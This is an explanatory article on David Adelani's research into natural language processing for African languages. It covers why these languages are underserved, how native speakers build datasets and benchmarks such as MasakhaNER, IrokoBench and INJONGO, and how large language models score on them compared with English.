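# David Ifeoluwa Adelani on African Languages and the Testing of AI Models

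## Who is David Adelani, and why does he say AI underserves speakers of African languages?

David Ifeoluwa Adelani is a Nigerian computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of text and speech, for languages that have little of either in digital form. He has been an assistant professor at McGill University in Montreal since August 2024, and is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. He was born in Abeokuta, speaks Yoruba natively, and worked at Nigeria's communications ministry before moving to Saarland University in Germany, where he finished a doctorate on African-language NLP in 2023. Schmidt Sciences, which gave him a fellowship in 2025, lists him as a director of the Masakhane Research Foundation in its profile *David Ifeoluwa Adelani*. He writes on his website that he is now extending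 his research to South and South-East Asia and to indigenous languages of the Americas.

Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a grassroots research community for African-language technology. Adelani joined in 2020, at the first workshop on African natural language processing (NLP). In *Datasets for African Languages with David Adelani*, a 2021 episode of the podcast The Good Robot, he said he was attracted by the community's openness. Linguists and policymakers took part alongside programmers, and anyone could see what a project was doing. He described the mission as strengthening NLP research in African languages, by Africans and for Africans, with help from like-minded people elsewhere. The community then had more than 400 members in 30 African countries. In January 2022, he told AIhub's *New voices in AI* that it had over 1,000 people on the messaging service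 Slack, about 100 of them active.

Those two interviews, which he gave as a doctoral student before the release of ChatGPT, contain most of what he has said in public about causes. *Making Invisible Languages Exist* (2026), an article by staff of IVADO, a Montreal research consortium that funds some of his work, also quotes him, but much of its argument is the writers' own. He has lectured widely, including at DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon in 2023 and at Princeton in October 2025. The abstract for the Princeton talk, *Scaling Multilingual Evaluation of LLMs to Many Languages*, described the abilities of language models as limited to a few high-resource languages. He had also written or co-written nearly 50 papers by early 2024, but some have dozens of authors, so their findings are the work of a group and their opinions may not be his.

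Adelani came to the subject through a small problem in Yoruba. The language is tonal, and its spelling shows tone with marks on the letters, which writers often leave out. Without the marks, many words become ambiguous, which makes both speech recognition and translation worse. In 2018 Adelani thought of restoring the marks by treating the task as translation, from unmarked sentences to marked ones. He told AIhub that someone else published the idea first and that the two ended up working together.

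### The terms

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. This text, called the pretraining corpus, comes mostly from the web. The model's developers or others can later train it further on new text, for instance in African languages, which is called continued pre-training.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Adelani co-wrote, reports that some researchers find this definition too narrow and think it should also include other resources and social and political conditions. The broader definition fits Adelani's argument, since several of the causes he names are political.

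To compare models, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Suppose a team wants to test a model's knowledge of school history in Hausa. It can run English questions through translation software, which produces machine-translated data, or pay people to translate them, which produces human-translated data. In both cases the questions keep their original subjects, such as the American Civil War. The team can also have Hausa speakers write questions about their own setting, which produces natively authored data. A developer who distrusts the model's Hausa can instead have software translate each question into English before the model receives it, a method called translate-test.

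### Web text and the number of speakers

More than 70 million people speak Hausa and over 12 million South Africans speak isiZulu, yet, as African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) points out, both count as low-resource because they have little presence on websites and in books. IVADO says Estonian, with about a million speakers, has better technological support than Hausa because Estonia generates so much digital data, but it gives no test scores for the comparison. Adelani said in 2022 that for a lot of languages, the only corpus is probably the Bible.

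*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on the shortage. Adelani and three others wrote it to work out which African languages are ready for inclusion in AI safety tests. In June 2025, 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active language editions were in African languages. That is about 15%, though Africa has over 2,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Even this share overstates the coverage, because an edition may have very few articles. The 53 editions together had less than 5% of Wikipedia's 65 million articles, while the German edition alone had 4.6%.

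The wider web is even more lopsided. FineWeb2 is a public corpus of web text that developers use to train multilingual models. Excluding English, it has over 4 billion documents, of which 605 million are in Russian and 332 million in French. African languages together make up under 0.5%, or at most about 23 million documents. A few languages account for much of that share. Moroccan Arabic is the largest in FineWeb2 and Egyptian Arabic the largest on Wikipedia, with Afrikaans second in both, so a language like Wolof has far less than an equal share. These web counts depend on software that guesses the language of each page, and Azime and colleagues warn that the choice of software affects their results considerably.

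Does less text go with worse performance? Azime and colleagues checked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 14 African languages. For each language they took the amount of text in FineWeb2 and the model's score relative to English on two tasks, sorting sentences by topic and translating. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the languages on the two measures. If *d* is the gap between a language's two ranks and *n* is the number of languages, then, provided there are no ties,

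ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The value was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, with Zulu and Hausa behind it and Wolof among the weakest.

Azime and colleagues rightly ask readers to treat these numbers with caution because there are so few data points. If two lists ranked 14 languages identically, swapping the first and last languages on one list would lower the coefficient from 1 to about 0.26. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.88 for the translation figure, and 0.57 to 0.95 for topic classification. So the link with topic classification looks fairly solid, while the one with translation could be strong or nearly absent.

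Testing more languages would narrow those ranges but would not settle the cause. OpenAI has not published what it trained GPT-4o on, so FineWeb2 is only a proxy for its training data. Languages with more web text also tend to have more schooling, more publishing and more settled spelling, any of which might help a model. Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's poor translation scores to known problems in the test set, and suspect that models do worse on Amharic because of how they break up its script. They claim only "partial support" for the idea that scarce data explains weak performance, which seems right.

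### Who chooses

IVADO reports Adelani as saying that the exclusion of African languages results from choices, and he does not accept the shortage of text as inevitable. "Someone in San Francisco decides which languages matter," he says. He then asks whether that person has even considered fifty million people in Africa whose language is invisible to technology, though he does not say which language he means.

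This explanation is compatible with the one from web data. When a company trains on whatever text the web offers, the mix of languages depends on what is online. But the company could pay for more text, and it decides which languages to test and which to promise its customers. Alabi and colleagues note that the official lists of supported languages for three 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, included no African language. These lists are better evidence of the companies' priorities than of the models' abilities, since a model may be able to handle languages that its company doesn't officially support.

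Developers also choose a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into short pieces, or tokens, before a model processes it. They usually derive the tokens from whatever is frequent in their corpus, so a common English word stays whole while a long isiZulu one may break into many. More tokens require more computing and raise the bill for anyone who pays by the token. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Adelani co-wrote, evaluated ten LLMs on questions in 16 African languages and associated inefficient tokenization with higher computing needs and lower accuracy. It is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy comes from the tokenizer, since the languages it handles badly often have little training text.

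### History, money and people

In 2022, Adelani said he was excited to work on languages that researchers had neglected for so long. He named colonisation, too little government funding, and the speakers themselves, who "have not done a lot for their language", as reasons for the neglect. He did not elaborate, but where courts, ministries and schools work in English, French or Portuguese, people write less in their own languages, so programs that gather text from the web find less in those languages. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, writing without Adelani in *Where Are We?* (2025), also blame historical policies that favoured foreign languages. In UBC News' *UBC scholar helping AI overcome its language barrier* (2023), Ife Adebara had described how the damage reinforces itself, as people who feel they must use technology put more into other languages and use their own less.

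Policy explains only part of the gap. Many African languages are mostly spoken rather than written, according to the BBC's *Lost in translation*, so their text corpora would be small under any government. To address this, Adelani planned in 2022 to do more work on speech, which also reaches people who cannot read.

His remark about the speakers is slightly at odds with what he had told The Good Robot a year earlier. He complained then that researchers collected African-language text from social media or Wikipedia without involving any speakers, and that speakers who did take part often weren't paid properly or mentioned in the publication. Both can be true, but such treatment would partly explain what he later described.

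Adelani's 2024 curriculum vitae gives an idea of the scale of funding. It lists five research grants, several of them shared, ranging from $2,000 for a collection of English–Yoruba translations to about $208,000 for conversational data and benchmarks in African languages. They total about $431,000 over four years. The evidence on government support is weaker. Azime and colleagues count 12 of 54 African countries with a national AI policy, but having a policy doesn't show how much a government spends. Most people who answered their questionnaire saw government support as minimal or unclear, though the questionnaire was informal.

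Adelani's complaint about neglect is weaker now than it was in 2022. Whitehead (2026) reports in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* that in August 2026 the LINGUA Africa programme selected 26 projects in more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. Two months later, Adegoke (2026), in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa*, described the absence of these languages from LLMs as a major concern for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders. However, neither this concern nor the list of projects shows how much money is arriving.

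Adelani said in 2021 that entrepreneurs were "very sceptical" about African languages because they did not know what the market was worth. People at home in Nigeria have similar doubts and ask him whether his research will create jobs. He answers that it could, if someone builds a company on it.

Adelani put the small number of African AI scientists first among the causes when he was asked in 2021 what Masakhane was trying to fix. He argued that people cannot solve a problem without the skills for it, and he wanted investment in education, mentoring and internships at leading laboratories. He also thought most African labs could not afford the graphics processors on which researchers normally train and run models, so he wanted models that work on an ordinary computer chip. Research on African languages has since grown. Alabi and colleagues found about 47 papers on African-language NLP from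 2019 and more than 207 from 2023. They counted papers regardless of who wrote them, so the increase does not measure the number of African researchers. Over 70% of the languages covered appeared in fewer than five papers.

### A patient at the clinic

The IVADO article opens with a patient who cannot describe her symptoms because no digital tool handles her language, so someone has to go with her to every appointment. The example is the writers' own, but it is a good illustration of where the shortage of data causes harm.

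Say she speaks only Oromo and the doctor only English. A translation tool first has to turn her speech into text, which requires training on transcribed recordings of Oromo. It then has to translate that text into English and the doctor's reply into Oromo. Azime and colleagues found translation into African languages especially hard for the models they examined, since a model must produce the language as well as understand it. Finally, the tool has to read the reply aloud. A mistake at any of these steps carries through to the next, and neither she nor the doctor can catch it.

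Typing her question into a chatbot may not help. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in various languages and used software to identify the language of each reply. It generally answered French and Swahili prompts in the same language, but with Oromo, Tigrinya and Bambara it frequently failed or fell back on English. They checked only the language of the replies, so their results don't show whether medical advice would have been sound in any of these languages.

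Marie Maltais, Adelani's doctoral student, made the remark in the article about sparing patients this stress. Adelani's own closest statement is from 2021, when he said that AI in African languages could do some good in health, food security and education, and that it would be more interesting if Africans who understand these problems took part in the work.

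## Why have native speakers make the data when machines can translate?

Adelani objected that it was unfair for researchers to collect African-language text without involving, paying or crediting speakers of those languages. He also had a practical reason for involving them, telling The Good Robot in 2021 that people who help to build a model can point out, for example, that it works for Bantu languages but fails for West African ones.

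In his doctoral dissertation, *Natural language processing for African languages*, Adelani (2025) uses the term "participatory research" for the alternative, in which speakers of a language, dataset curators, programmers and evaluation experts develop the data and the models together. Masakhane pioneered this approach for machine translation, and Adelani used it to make datasets in 21 languages.

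### MasakhaNER

The first of these datasets dealt with named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding dates and the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Suppose a news story reports that the Emir of Kano has honoured a man called Zhang, who has lived in Nigeria for 18 years. The program should label Zhang as a person, Kano and Nigeria as places and "18 years" as a date. Spell-checkers, search tools and voice assistants use NER. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains why programs designed for English can perform poorly on other languages. Amharic script has no capital letters to mark names, and the ten languages in the dataset have six spellings of "Nigeria" between them.

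Adelani had planned a dataset for Yoruba alone. When he described it at Masakhane's weekly meeting, so many people wanted one for their own language that the project grew to cover ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Luo, Swahili and Wolof. He told The Good Robot that more than 40 volunteers annotated the data, and that the work could take a person 10 or 20 hours. He sent them encouraging messages and sat in on weekly sessions, sometimes for languages he didn't speak.

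The annotators took sentences from local news outlets so that the names would matter to readers in the region. They labelled them according to a standard guide and met in workshops to settle their disagreements. Their final agreement was about 0.96 or higher in every language on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it was measured after the discussions. In the follow-up project, the Nigerian Pidgin annotators began at 0.65 and reached 0.97 after their coordinator went through the disputed cases with them. The high scores show that the annotators settled on a common reading, but two people who used the same guide without discussing the cases might well have agreed less.

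Nobody was paid for the first dataset. Instead, every annotator became one of the paper's 61 authors. Adelani said that volunteers worked harder when a conference deadline was coming and they knew their names would be on the paper. Authorship was also rare at African institutions, which accounted for only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five main NLP conferences in 2019.

Authorship credit is worth most to people who want a research career, and it provides no income. The group seems to have recognised this. For *MasakhaNER 2.0*, a second version with 20 languages, Adelani, Neubig and colleagues (2022) paid annotators $10 an hour, at a pace of about 200 sentences an hour. At that rate, one pass through the 9,824 Yoruba sentences takes 49 hours and costs about $490, before any checking. Even with pay, the choice of languages depended partly on where the team could find volunteers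 who spoke them.

### Tone marks and web text

Yoruba shows what can go wrong when no speaker checks the text. The language has three tones. An acute accent marks a high tone and a grave accent marks a low one, while writers usually leave the middle tone unmarked. A dot under *e*, *o* or *s* indicates a different sound. *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages* (Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, 2019), which Adelani co-wrote, lists *owó* (money), *òwò* (business), *ọwọ́* (hand), *ọwọ̀* (broom), *ọ̀wọ̀* (honour) and *ọ̀wọ́* (group). Without the marks, all six words are spelled *owo*.

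Programs that gather web pages don't detect the missing marks that a Yoruba reader would notice at once. Many pages lack these marks, partly because they are hard to type on ordinary keyboards. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2022), in *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*, report that Voice of America's websites leave out tone marks and that the BBC follows the Yoruba spelling rules only in its headlines. A model trained on such pages treats six words as one, and can leave out the marks in its own output. For *MasakhaNER 2.0*, native speakers put the marks back by hand before anyone began labelling names.

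Even careful editions of the same Yoruba text differ in their tone marks and dots. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) presents 24,905 Yoruba sentences and compares 1,112 of them with the texts they came from. More than 95% of the words were identical, but 34% of the sentences had at least one such difference. Some of these differences may be mistakes by the corpus's curators.

A participatory project needs contributors who can read and write the language as well as speak it. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed point out that many educated Africans cannot read or write their indigenous languages, because their schooling was in English, French or Portuguese. This leaves fewer people to choose from, and the project also needs someone to check what the contributors write.

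### Curated text against bulk text

How much harm does bad web text do? Alabi and colleagues tried to measure it for Yoruba and for Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. Their experiment belongs to the period before LLMs and used word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers for each word, which a program adjusts until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. For two words with lists *u* and *v*, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

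cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

Facebook had published embeddings for hundreds of languages, made from Wikipedia and, for some languages, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Alabi and colleagues used the same software, fastText, to make their own from texts that native speakers had assessed. To compare the two sets, speakers translated a standard English list of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. For Twi they kept only 274 pairs, because the rest contained words that became phrases in translation. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the human ratings and the cosines between the paired words' embeddings.

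Facebook's Wikipedia embeddings had a correlation of only 0.14 in both Yoruba and Twi. Adding Common Crawl increased the Yoruba vocabulary from about 22,000 words to 151,000, but the correlation fell to 0.07. The researchers roughly estimated that 135,000 of those words weren't Yoruba and were mostly English, French or Arabic. Embeddings trained on the curated texts reached 0.39 in Yoruba and 0.44 in Twi, a large improvement but still below the 0.67 to 0.78 of English embeddings.

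The results are mixed on whether quality matters more than quantity. The best Yoruba score came from the largest collection, which included over 10 million words from Jehovah's Witnesses publications. A small collection of clean text scored 0.32. In Twi, fastText did equally well with the small and large collections, and the score of 0.44 required different software that gives more weight to single characters. Native speakers judged the Jehovah's Witnesses texts clean in Yoruba but noisy in Twi, where they mix dialects and contain spelling errors, a difference that the publisher's name alone would not have revealed.

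LLMs have since replaced word embeddings for most purposes, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the same study also tested Google's multilingual BERT, an early relative of today's models. Further training on the Yoruba texts raised its score for finding names from 27 to 56 out of 100. The researchers removed the tone marks for that test, so the marks cannot explain the gain.

### IrokoBench

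MasakhaNER started with text from African news outlets, the closest of these sources to natively authored data. For 11 of the 20 languages in the second version, the team couldn't find enough of this text, so they used news that people had translated from English or French. Translated text often sounds slightly unnatural, an effect linguists call translationese, but the team noticed no serious problems.

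For comparing languages, human-translated data even has an advantage, because every language gets the same questions. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, chose it for this reason. They presented the benchmark, whose name comes from a West African hardwood, at the NAACL conference in April 2025. It covers 17 African languages and has three tasks, though one language, Vai, appears only in the arithmetic task:

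- In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. There are 600 test pairs.
- The knowledge task has 500 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and general facts.
- The third task consists of 250 word problems in school arithmetic, and the model must produce the exact number.

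A coordinator for each language recruited professional translators, who took about two months. Most worked from English, but the Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French, which they knew better. The coordinators corrected poor translations, and the project paid translators only after this check. It paid about $550 for 1,020 sentence pairs in South Africa and $356 for the same number in Nigeria, or 54 and 35 cents a pair.

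Machine translation would have been cheaper, but Adelani and colleagues argue that tests made this way contain noise and bias and can miss the cultural context. If the software mistranslates a question, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model being tested is weak. Software was also not much use for checking the human translations. A program that estimates translation quality gave low scores to the Lingala, Twi and Wolof translations, but the team could not rely on it because its underlying model had never been trained on those languages.

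The 16 models tested averaged about 64 out of 100 in English and 35 in the African languages, which is 45% lower. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 86.9 in English and 59.0 in the African languages. It answered 77% of the knowledge questions correctly in Swahili but only 38% in Wolof; guessing would give 25%. These models are from 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date.

### Translating the questions back

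The same experiment included translate-test, using NLLB, a translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. The table gives average scores over the three tasks.

| Model | Questions in African languages | After machine translation into English | Original English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 25.6 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.0 | 46.5 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1 | 48.0 | 76.3 |
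| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 49.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 49.6 | 86.9 |

The first three models gained a lot, which Adelani and colleagues attribute to the models' heavy bias towards English. In arithmetic, Gemma rose from 28.5 to 46.1. Gemini and GPT-4o lost about nine points each. The likely reason is that in translate-test the model works only from the translation, so the method helps only if the translator handles the language better than the model does. Wolof fits this explanation, as NLLB translates it poorly and Llama's score on the knowledge questions rose only from 31.6 to 32.8. Translation loses some meaning even from a well-supported language. When NLLB translated the French knowledge questions into English, GPT-4o's score dropped from 83.2 to 76.4.

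The set-up probably makes translate-test look better than it would be in practice. All the questions were first written in English or for English-language tests, so translate-test returns them to English. The answers are letters, labels or numbers, which don't need translating, whereas a person who asks for advice in Twi needs a reply in Twi. Adelani and colleagues doubt that users should have to translate every prompt into English.

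They also concede that questions originally written in African languages would have been better. They deliberately kept cultural material out of the knowledge task by choosing subjects they considered international. Measuring knowledge of African life requires questions written by native speakers, which Adelani and others collected for two later benchmarks, Injongo and Afri-MCQA.

### Training a model on translations

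So far machine translation looks like a poor substitute for speakers. The best evidence in its favor comes from a paper Adelani co-wrote. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a small version of NLLB to translate about 100 billion tokens of English educational web pages, sentence by sentence, into nine languages: Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. Each language took at most 168 hours on a single graphics processor. They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on the translations and the English originals, which totaled 1.7 trillion tokens.

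In Swahili the model averaged 44.4% on tests of comprehension and common-sense reasoning. Google's Gemma, with twice as many parameters, scored 40.2%, and AfriTeVa, a model built specifically for African languages, scored 40.6%. Across all nine languages the new model tied with Gemma at 43.8%. This much Swahili text would have been hard to get in any other way, and the result counts against the view that only speakers can supply useful training data.

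The model did much worse on tests where the language itself mattered. It scored 65% on French grammar and vocabulary, the lowest score in the comparison. It got 49% on COPAL-ID, a test of everyday reasoning that Indonesians wrote from scratch about their own culture. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. After Wang and colleagues trained the model a little further on a mixture that was half ordinary web text in the ten languages, its French score rose to 75% and its Indonesian score to 58%.

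This suggests that models can learn things from text by native speakers that translations leave out. But the new web pages also covered a wider range of subjects than the educational ones, which may account for part of the gain. The Swahili average did not improve. The team had so little untranslated Swahili that it had to repeat the same text, and it ran no test of Swahili grammar or culture, so nobody knows whether the French and Indonesian results carry over to an African language. Many of the tests on which the model did well are adapted from English ones, which may favor a model trained on translated English. Wang and colleagues also don't know whether the benefits would hold in much larger models.

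### When people translate badly

Human translations can also contain errors. FLORES is a set of sentences that professionals translated into 101 languages, and later 200. Researchers use it more than any other set to test translation software for African languages. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed checked the Yoruba part by hand and found incorrect tone marks at a rate of 12.4% and spelling errors at 5.3%, along with inconsistent spellings and loanwords that didn't follow Yoruba conventions.

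Errors like these distort the scores. The usual scoring method compares a program's output with the human translation, letter by letter or word by word, so a program that writes the right tone mark loses points if the human version has the wrong one. The errors can also carry over into other benchmarks that researchers have built from FLORES sentences, including SIB-200, a topic-classification test on which Adelani was the lead author.

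Azime and colleagues blame such faults for Yoruba's low translation scores, but the paper they cite, *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), is not about Yoruba. For that paper, native speakers reviewed and corrected the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu parts of the dataset. The manual check by Adebara and Abdul-Mageed supports the claim better, but it doesn't show by how many points the errors lowered the scores.

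IrokoBench may have a fault of its own, even though it had coordinators. On the Lingala inference task, GPT-4o scored 32.7%, and every other model with published results for each language scored within about two points of 33.3%, the score expected from guessing. One of those models had trained on Lingala text. Translating the task into English made no difference. Yet GPT-4o answered 61% of the Lingala knowledge questions correctly. This looks more like a problem with the Lingala inference file, such as labels in the wrong order, than a weakness shared by every model.

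### Where machine translation helps

Adelani's results support using machine translation to produce large amounts of training text for languages that have little of their own and a reasonably good translation system. They also support translate-test as a stopgap for models that are much stronger in English. But both uses depend on earlier work by speakers. In his dissertation, Adelani found that the best way to adapt a large translation model to a new African language was to train it further on a small number of high-quality translations. He aimed for 2,000 to 5,000 sentences per language because human work is expensive.

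His results don't support leaving the tests to machine translation, which can create safety risks as well as inaccurate scores. According to Azime and colleagues, developers usually start with machine-translated data when making a model safe in another language. If the translations are poor, dangerous behaviour in that language may go unnoticed. The researchers want local communities to take charge of collecting clean, verified text. The errors in FLORES suggest that those communities will also need money to have a second person check the text.

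## How does he test models beyond English, and what does cultural content add?

Paying translators for every language, as IrokoBench did, would be slow and expensive for hundreds of languages. Adelani's October 2025 talk at Princeton was about cheaper methods that reuse existing English datasets to test models in more than 200 languages. He also planned to present newer tests with more local cultural content. These tests cover far fewer languages because speakers have to write the material themselves.

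### One set of labels for 205 languages

The quicker method depends on FLORES, a set of sentences that professionals translated from English. For *SIB-200*, Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) had four native English speakers sort 2,009 of the English sentences by topic. FLORES has the same sentences in every language, so the team could copy each label to the translations without needing anyone to read Wolof, for example. At up to a minute per sentence, one pass took about 33 hours, less than a pass through the Yoruba part of *MasakhaNER 2.0* alone.

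The labels are less certain than MasakhaNER's, with agreement among the four annotators reaching only 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa. For instance, two put a sentence about the heart under science and two under health. The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts, and the team dropped categories that were small or hard to tell apart, which left 1,004 sentences in seven topics. A wrong English label carries over to all 205 languages, but it affects them equally, so it does little harm to comparisons between them.

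*Fleurs-SLU* (2025), which Adelani co-wrote, extends the method to speech. It uses Fleurs, a collection of recordings of people reading FLORES sentences aloud in 102 languages, with an average of 2.3 recordings per sentence. Each recording takes the topic label of its sentence. To test comprehension, the researchers matched the recordings to Belebele, a set of 900 multiple-choice questions about passages from FLORES. People speak more clearly when reading aloud than in conversation, so these tests are probably easier than tests using conversational speech.

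*mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which Adelani co-authored, combines these tests with others and compares results across regions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In both text and speech, the models had to name the language, pick the topic and answer comprehension questions. The text average also includes natural language inference, one of IrokoBench's three tasks.

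| Region | GPT-4o, text | Gemini, text | GPT-4o, speech | Gemini, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 67.8 | 74.0 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Americas and Oceania | 76.9 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| South-East Asia | 79.2 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| South Asia | 80.2 | 82.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| West and Central Asia | 87.6 | 87.5 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| East Asia | 89.6 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| Eastern Europe | 88.0 | 86.9 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
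| Rest of Europe | 90.8 | 89.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 |

Africa has the lowest text average for both models and the lowest speech average for GPT-4o. Gemini's speech average for Africa is level with its average for the Americas and Oceania, but only because Gemini had more trouble identifying African languages. It scored higher for Africa on spoken topics (69% against 45%) and spoken comprehension (56% against 51%).

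Africa also wasn't last in the written inference task. Gemini scored 64% on African languages and 47% on those of the Americas and Oceania. The other tests include few languages from the Americas and Oceania, and some of those are creoles. The inference data has 11, and Beyene and colleagues think these give a more realistic picture because more of them, such as Otomi, are truly low-resource. The tests may well give too favorable a picture of Africa too, since most of its 2,000 languages appear in none of them and the missing ones probably have less text than those included.

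The gap between language families is wider for speech than for text. In Atlantic-Congo languages, the family that includes Yoruba and Zulu, Gemini answered 73% of comprehension questions correctly from text and 52% from recordings. In Indo-European languages, it answered 88% correctly from text and 78% from recordings. This matters for Adelani's argument because many African languages are mostly spoken. Beyene and colleagues ran each task only once, with a single English prompt, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the differences here are much larger.

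### What a translated test leaves out

A test translated from English also keeps the topics of the original. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), including Adelani, measured how much this matters for MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test other languages. They took 50 questions from each subject and had at least three people judge whether each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

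By majority vote, 28% of the 2,850 questions required cultural or regional knowledge. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels and African culture for 1.1%, or three or four questions. Of the region labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. The 28% includes every culture and region, although the paper's introduction describes it as questions that need knowledge of Western cultures. The share of all questions that need such knowledge is probably nearer 24%.

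A student in Kano who speaks excellent Hausa could still get a translated question about US law wrong, while a model could answer it correctly without knowing anything about Nigeria. This problem is less common in science, technology and mathematics, where people judged only about 3% of the questions culturally sensitive, compared with 68% in the humanities. A translated physics question is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can work in Hausa.

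Singh and colleagues also argue that the cultural questions distort the ranking of models. They ranked 14 models on the full sample, then separately on its culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the full-sample ranking, the neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 changes in rank per language, and the sensitive ones produced 5.7. But the neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them would resemble the full-sample ranking anyway. The two averages were also closer in low-resource languages, at 3.3 and 3.7. The questions barely cover Africa, which is a more serious fault than the changes in rank and one that better translation can't fix.

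### Requests that speakers wrote

For *INJONGO* (2025), Yu, Alabi and colleagues, with Adelani as last author, asked native speakers of 16 African languages to write their own requests to a digital assistant, on subjects such as banking, travel, home and dining. Suppose a woman writes in Hausa that she wants to send 5,000 naira to her sister in Kano on Friday. In intent detection, the model has to recognise that she wants to transfer money. In slot filling, it has to pick out the amount, the recipient, the place and the day.

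Intent detection has a simple percentage score. For slot filling, researchers use the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's marked details that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the real details that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the model marks two details in the Hausa request and gets one right, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/4. Its F1 score is then about 33 out of 100.

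Yu and colleagues report in the abstract of *INJONGO* that GPT-4o detected 70.6% of intents in the African languages, compared with about 81% in English, and that its F1 score for slot filling was 26. A results table in the paper gives 65.1% and 33.3 instead. By either set of figures, GPT-4o usually understood what the person wanted but missed most of the details, and a banking assistant that can't find the amount or the recipient can't make a transfer. Smaller models trained on the speakers' requests did better than GPT-4o on intents in the African languages and about equally well in English. A company that wants such an assistant may therefore do better to pay speakers to write examples than to pay for a large general model.

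Yu and colleagues compared English training data with African content and English training data with Western content, testing how well the resulting models handled requests in African languages. The African content worked better, but its advantage faded once there were 25 or more examples of each intent. Local content seems to help when there are only a few examples to train on, but a fairly small amount of extra data makes up for its absence.

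### Questions about photographs

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), which Adelani again co-authored, tested cultural knowledge more directly. The benchmark has about 7,500 pairs of questions about photographs from 12 countries. Each pair has the same question in English and in one of 15 African languages. Native speakers wrote and recorded both versions, except that the Sesotho and Zulu pairs have no English recordings.

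The team hired annotators who lived in the countries concerned, and preferred photographs the annotators had taken themselves. Each annotator first submitted 50 questions and received feedback, and those who passed wrote the other 450 or so. A coordinator who spoke the language then reviewed everything. The paper's demographic details list one annotator per language, so one man aged 30 to 40 apparently chose what represents Yoruba culture in about 500 questions. Another Yoruba speaker might have chosen quite differently.

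A model that gets one of these questions wrong may not have understood the language or may not know the dish in the photograph. To separate these causes, Tonja and colleagues compared the English and African-language versions. They also ran control experiments with two tasks from IrokoBench that need little African knowledge. Each cell below gives the percentage correct in English and then in the African languages. Guessing would score about 33% on inference and 25% on the other two tasks.

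| Model | Inference | General knowledge | Afri-MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 / 76.3 | 94.0 / 83.5 | 78.7 / 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 78.3 / 51.2 | 62.2 / 37.6 | 55.2 / 41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 81.1 / 34.3 | 73.8 / 36.1 | 49.8 / 31.3 |

Gemini lost only 2.4 points on Afri-MCQA when the questions changed from English to an African language. It got 21% wrong even in English, where language is unlikely to be the reason, so most of its errors must have come from lacking knowledge about what was in the picture or failing to recognise it. Qwen lost 18 points from the same change. Its inference score in the African languages was no better than guessing, which suggests that it barely understood them.

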